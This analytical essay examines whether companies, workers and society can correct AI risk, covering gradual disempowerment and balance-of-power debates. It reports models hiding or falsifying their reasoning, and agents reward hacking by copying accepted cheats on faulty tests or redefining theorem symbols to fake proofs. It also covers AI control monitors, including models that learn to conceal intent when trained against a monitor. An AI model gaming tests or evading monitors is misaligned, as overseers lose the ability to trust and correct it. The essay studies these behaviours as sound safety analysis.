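A company's employees can sometimes see a problem that its tests miss. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, reports on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it. Hidden or misleading reasoning would weaken OpenAI's monitoring, which relies on that reasoning.

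Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security.

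The two dozen sources were anonymous and may not represent thousands of employees. But they know the models well, and many AI employees own shares in their companies, which gives them a financial reason to play down such problems. Their doubts are therefore better evidence of a real problem than the same doubts from a competitor.

Staff at both companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. This would stop criminals and careless customers from using them, but the companies would also stop learning from releases, which OpenAI has long relied on. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use would do little about a misaligned model that could escape or do harm inside the company.

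Employees can sometimes make a company change its plans. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to design AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. Staff pressure may therefore stop a particular project without preventing the company from starting a similar one later.

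### What correction at a cost would look like

A company that only wants to look careful will still make cheap repairs. Suppose a company that puts safety first would make such a repair 95 percent of the time, and a company that cares only about appearances would make it 90 percent of the time. The repair would then be very weak evidence of which kind of company made it. If the repair cost billions, the figures might be 60 and 5 percent. The company that puts safety first would be twelve times as likely to make that repair, so the evidence would be much stronger.

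Companies do sometimes accept large costs. In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the painkiller, recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, which cost more than $100 million. It then introduced packaging that showed whether anyone had opened it, and most of its customers came back. But the deaths were public, and few people would have bought Tylenol if the company had done nothing. An AI company that finds a dangerous tendency in an unreleased model faces no such pressure from customers.

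A company would provide more convincing evidence if it gave up a valuable model or training run because of a danger only it knew about, let outsiders check its reasons, and resumed only after meeting a standard it had set beforehand. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the best candidate so far, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers its pause in training a competitive disadvantage. But the slowdown followed a public attack on another company, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Anthropic's delay may have been a response to something only it knew, but Anthropic did not say in its statement to Axios how long the delay lasted or what it lost by delaying.

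OpenAI now wants companies to share this burden. In late 2026 it proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that slowing development safely will need government action as well as cooperation between companies. The White House Accord shows that competitors can accept the same deadlines, but it does not require them to stop at any threshold. OpenAI's proposal would, but the company has not yet decided where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

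A company might also abandon a dangerous project without telling anyone, so public cases probably understate how often companies restrain themselves. They understate failures of restraint too, because a company that finds a danger and continues anyway has even more reason to keep quiet.

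## Correction when AI systems replace the people who do it

Google's engineers could push the company out of Project Maven because it needed them, and OpenAI could hardly have replaced 700 of its 770 employees in 2023. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a threat to leave would put much less pressure on their employers. The last of the six questions is whether a loop that works today will still work under the conditions AI creates, and one of those conditions may be that employers need far fewer people.

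### How replacing people could weaken the loops

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most detailed case that many loops would fail. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work.
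3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI systems will also be better than people at pursuing whatever already pays, including things that harm people.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry lobbies a government.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

This can happen without any AI system planning it. A firm that insists on human decisions loses customers to a faster firm that doesn't. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI.

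The second step matters most, because people rarely notice this kind of influence while they have it. A government that orders its soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. In August 1991 Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Automated weapons might not refuse such an order. Beliefs have a similar limit, since one that is bad for its followers tends to run out of them. The Shakers, an American religious movement that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have two or three. If AI systems could keep a belief going without human followers, it could do much more harm before it died out.

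One system can sometimes make up for the failure of another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the government for their living just as the government stopped depending on them for revenue.

### States that live on oil

States that get most of their money from oil already depend less on their citizens than most states do. They can do without income tax and use the oil revenue to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by AI profits to become less responsive to its citizens for the same reason.

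The evidence on oil is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to collect most of the profits. This reply fits the theory, because the money has to reach the government before it can make the government independent.

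Norway is the optimist's best example. It was a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and still is, which suggests that good institutions can survive oil wealth if they are in place first. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so their government has always needed them. Even the least democratic oil states need human soldiers, police and officials. AI could replace those people as well as the taxpayers, so the experience of oil states may understate the risk from AI.

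### What people would still own and control

The main objection is that people could lose their jobs and still keep their property, votes and legal powers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems can invest for these owners. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. For example, if AI systems received 80 percent of all income and people received 20 percent, a 50 percent tax on the AI systems' income, paid out to everyone, would raise people's share to 60 percent.

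The critique also doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would let themselves lose control, because there are few of them and their AI systems, if honest, would warn them. So the author expects competition to concentrate power in a small group of people, and thinks this or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than well-aligned AI disempowering everyone.

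This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose influence, but it gives much less support to the forecast that society will correct AI risk, because most of the processes in that forecast rely on ordinary customers, workers and voters. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1 percent. If most people lost their wages, they would lose nearly all their economic influence unless a government restored it.

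Ownership can also stop giving people power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. Formal authority can outlast real authority too. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend it. British kings noticed they were losing their powers, though, and Charles I fought a civil war over his and was beheaded. Their history is better evidence that formal power can become empty than that its holders will give it up quietly.

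*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining influence. For example, a country that hands its tax system to AI but can still take it back has not yet lost control of it.

The online critique suggests that people can deal with these problems as they arise, because they would emerge slowly and AI could help. A slow pace does make problems easier to notice, but people's power to respond may shrink while they wait. If a general strike would stop nearly the whole economy today, but AI could later run nine-tenths of it unaided, the same strike would then stop only a tenth. Laws that protect people's influence would therefore be easier to win before people have lost much of it.

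### What workers' share of income shows

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, one might expect workers to receive a smaller share of income. Pay and benefits now make up only about half of American income.

That is weak evidence for the theory. The measure behind it leaves out what self-employed people earn, and it has been drifting down since about 1970, long before today's AI. Economists have blamed weaker trade unions, foreign competition and older kinds of automation. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that labour's share had stayed near 60 percent for over a century, but their figure counts part of self-employed earnings, so the ten-point gap between the two figures doesn't show a sudden fall.

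Workers' share of national income can also fall while their pay rises. If national income rises from 100 to 110 and pay rises from 51 to 54, workers earn about 6 percent more, but their share drops from 51 to about 49 percent. The boom in data centres could lower their share this way without replacing any workers. Part of the income the boom generates makes no one richer, because it only covers the cost of chips that wear out or become obsolete.

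Income is also an indirect measure of influence. A few hundred air traffic controllers earn a tiny share of national income but can close a country's airports. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These would be more useful than the labour share because they could show people losing control even while wages were rising.

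### Whether people would resist

The argument for gradual disempowerment should meet the same standard as the optimists' arguments. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually reacted to disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Many of the people AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ by place, since Europe protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls its companies more tightly.

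This criticism is largely right. Kulveit and colleagues recommend regulation, taxes on AI and stronger democratic institutions, but they give little attention to how people would fight back unprompted. The votes against data centres in November 2026 show that some people already do.

But resistance does not always lead to correction. The machine-breakers lost, while Hollywood's writers won limits on how studios may use AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. The writers succeeded because the studios could not make new scripted shows without them. Jedlička's mechanism is therefore most reliable while employers still need the people who are resisting.

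Voters could resist without withholding their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on the legal status of AI agents, suggests they could keep AI out of critical sectors or let AI-run companies grow only as they proved trustworthy. They could also require developers to train AI systems in different ways, to prevent "a monoculture of AI goals". This requirement matters if people hope AI systems will keep each other under control.

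### Rivals that keep each other in check

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs an investment fund, stated that hope clearly when he reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. His review, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), described human society as "a collection of depraved agents" who are "kept in check by each other". He gave China as an example of a misaligned agent, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Another example was Amazon, which has great power and aims that differ from the public's, but which society more or less directs towards useful ends. He expected similar competition to restrain a misaligned AI system, since people could use many other AI systems against it.

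Carlsmith replied in the same document that rivals can restrain each other without protecting anyone else. No single human rules the world, and human groups constantly compete, but chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. He imagined several powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. None could defeat the others, but people would still have lost control.

Whether a balance of power helps a weak party depends on how the power is divided. Suppose any coalition with more than half of the world's power gets its way. If two AI blocs have 45 percent each and people have 10, neither bloc can win alone and people can decide between them, so people matter as much as either bloc. If three blocs have 30 percent each and people have 10, any two blocs can win without people, and people can't give any single bloc a majority, so their support makes no difference.

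Siam, now Thailand, was in roughly the first position in the 1890s. It stayed independent partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it had to give up a lot of territory. People would also start with advantages that chimpanzees never had, including property, laws and the ability to design the AI systems they would bargain with. Carlsmith accepted that complicated bargaining between people and moderately powerful AI systems was likely, and called it a source of comfort.

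Carlsmith thought people could stay competitive by building aligned AI systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which would be excellent but might be too difficult. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as weaker AI tools and control of computer chips, which he called "a temporary fix if it works at all". Aschenbrenner had more faith in those advantages. He said that if an AI system went wrong, the navy could stop its shipments of chips and missiles could destroy its data centres. Carlsmith replied that a system needs far less computing power once it is trained, and that it could hide, or persuade people to protect it.

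Aschenbrenner also thought it would be easy to tell one AI system to fight another. Carlsmith pointed out that a misaligned system would have its own reasons for fighting, and that its owner would be tempted to give it more resources to help it win. Governments have made this mistake with human allies. The United States supplied the Shah of Iran with a large, modern arsenal, which passed to a hostile government when he fell in 1979.

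### What Aschenbrenner has written since

In 2021 Aschenbrenner gave only a 25 percent chance that by 2070 anyone could build the kind of system Carlsmith feared. He said this was an important part of his optimism, because people would have many years to learn from other advanced AI first. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now expects such a system in about two years. His confidence that people would have time to prepare depended on the earlier forecast, though the argument that rivals check each other doesn't depend on either one.

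He also called controlling AI systems much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem" in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* (chapter IIIc, "Superalignment"). He wrote "I am not a doomer" and thought the problem was solvable, but he warned that failure "could easily be catastrophic".

The same essay proposed that the American government take over the leading AI laboratories, which would leave fewer independent rivals to check one another. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a commentator's review of his forecasts, quotes his reassurance that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". This is an argument from past survival, but those checks have always depended on human judges, soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate. Their record is therefore weak evidence that they would hold under a government that no longer needs such people.

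### When the checkers share a flaw

In 2021 Aschenbrenner recognized that his argument would fail if many AI systems were all misaligned in a similar way and deceived people together. He called the question of whether this would happen "fairly central" but found it implausible, since American and Chinese military systems, for example, would have every incentive to oppose each other.

Carlsmith answered that this conflates three possibilities: AI systems may all be misaligned, they may all deceive people, and they may work together. They could all be misaligned without working together. If nobody knows how to make powerful AI systems safe, every company that builds one will build a misaligned one, even if the systems never communicate.

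A shared flaw greatly reduces the value of having many systems. Suppose each of five AI systems has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, all five are misaligned only once in 100,000 cases. If half of each system's risk comes from a training method they all use, all five are misaligned about 5 percent of the time, and adding five more systems would barely help. A safeguard can also introduce a shared flaw. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers that the software was supposed to protect.

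Systems with the same flaw might still restrain each other if they had different goals, as rival criminals do. Nobody has measured how often the most capable AI systems would fail together in a real attempt to gain power. But researchers have tested whether ordinary AI agents report or copy each other's cheating.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem.

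Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams whose members could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7 to 94 percent exaggerates the teammate's influence. The teams' instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A later experiment is a better comparison because it changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

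| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Not every model failed, then, which supports Aschenbrenner's doubts about correlated failure. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. People therefore can't choose a reliable checker by manufacturer alone.

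In one experiment, AI agents kept cheating even though an AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat. The reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. The reviewer was another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, so a model that cheats readily can still recognise cheating. Detection didn't stop the cheating because the record of rejected cheats also showed other agents how to cheat.

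The experiments are weaker evidence about rivals, because the agents were teammates with nothing to gain by exposing each other. Systems from competing companies might have a lot to gain. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, but a fresh agent working from the first agent's notes was only slightly more likely to cheat than usual.

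### Agents that object

Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. When one of six teammates had cheated and nobody had labelled the work as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

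In a less controlled case, objectors had no power. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by changing the meaning of the theorem's symbols. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents used it to "solve" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

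About 24 percent of the agents objected. They outnumbered the agents that cheated, so the agents had not all failed in the same way. The objectors checked the false proofs, warned others and filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating. They could detect the problem and had a motive to correct it, but they lacked the power to act, which is the subject of the fourth of the six questions.

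The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is less encouraging. Some agents refused to take part, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no current evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. It also says that agents were unlikely to discover the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the agents that knew most about the attack were among the least likely to object to it.

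### Where AI monitors have helped

AI monitors work better when they can block an action or alert a person who can. In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research told GPT-4 to write programs with hidden flaws. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that the researchers trusted not to plot against them, rated how suspicious each program was. It could also rewrite suspicious code, and people inspected a small number of programs. The best setups were substantially safer than simpler methods and kept much of GPT-4's usefulness.

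People designed this arrangement, chose a checker too weak to be dangerous, and kept the final decision, so it is not quite the mutual checking that Aschenbrenner had in mind. It may also stop working if the gap between the two models grows so wide that the weaker one can't understand what the stronger one writes.

A company can ruin a good monitor by training a model against it. Vaid describes earlier research in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing the monitor's checks, it kept cheating under strong training but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

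Vaid suggests accepting an agent's work only after it passes hidden tests, delivering warnings before acceptance, and letting honest agents reverse a mistaken acceptance. In the experiments, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent with one added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might help more, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

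These changes would make AI monitors more effective, but people would still have to keep up with the actions the monitors flag. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day and a monitor flags one in 10,000. Twenty employees could review the 1,000 flagged actions by checking 50 each. If the agents' work grew tenfold, the same employees could review only a tenth of the flags. The company would have to hire another 180 people, make the monitor less sensitive, or let it handle most flagged actions without human review. The last option would probably be the cheapest, but it would leave the company with few people able to tell when the monitor was wrong.
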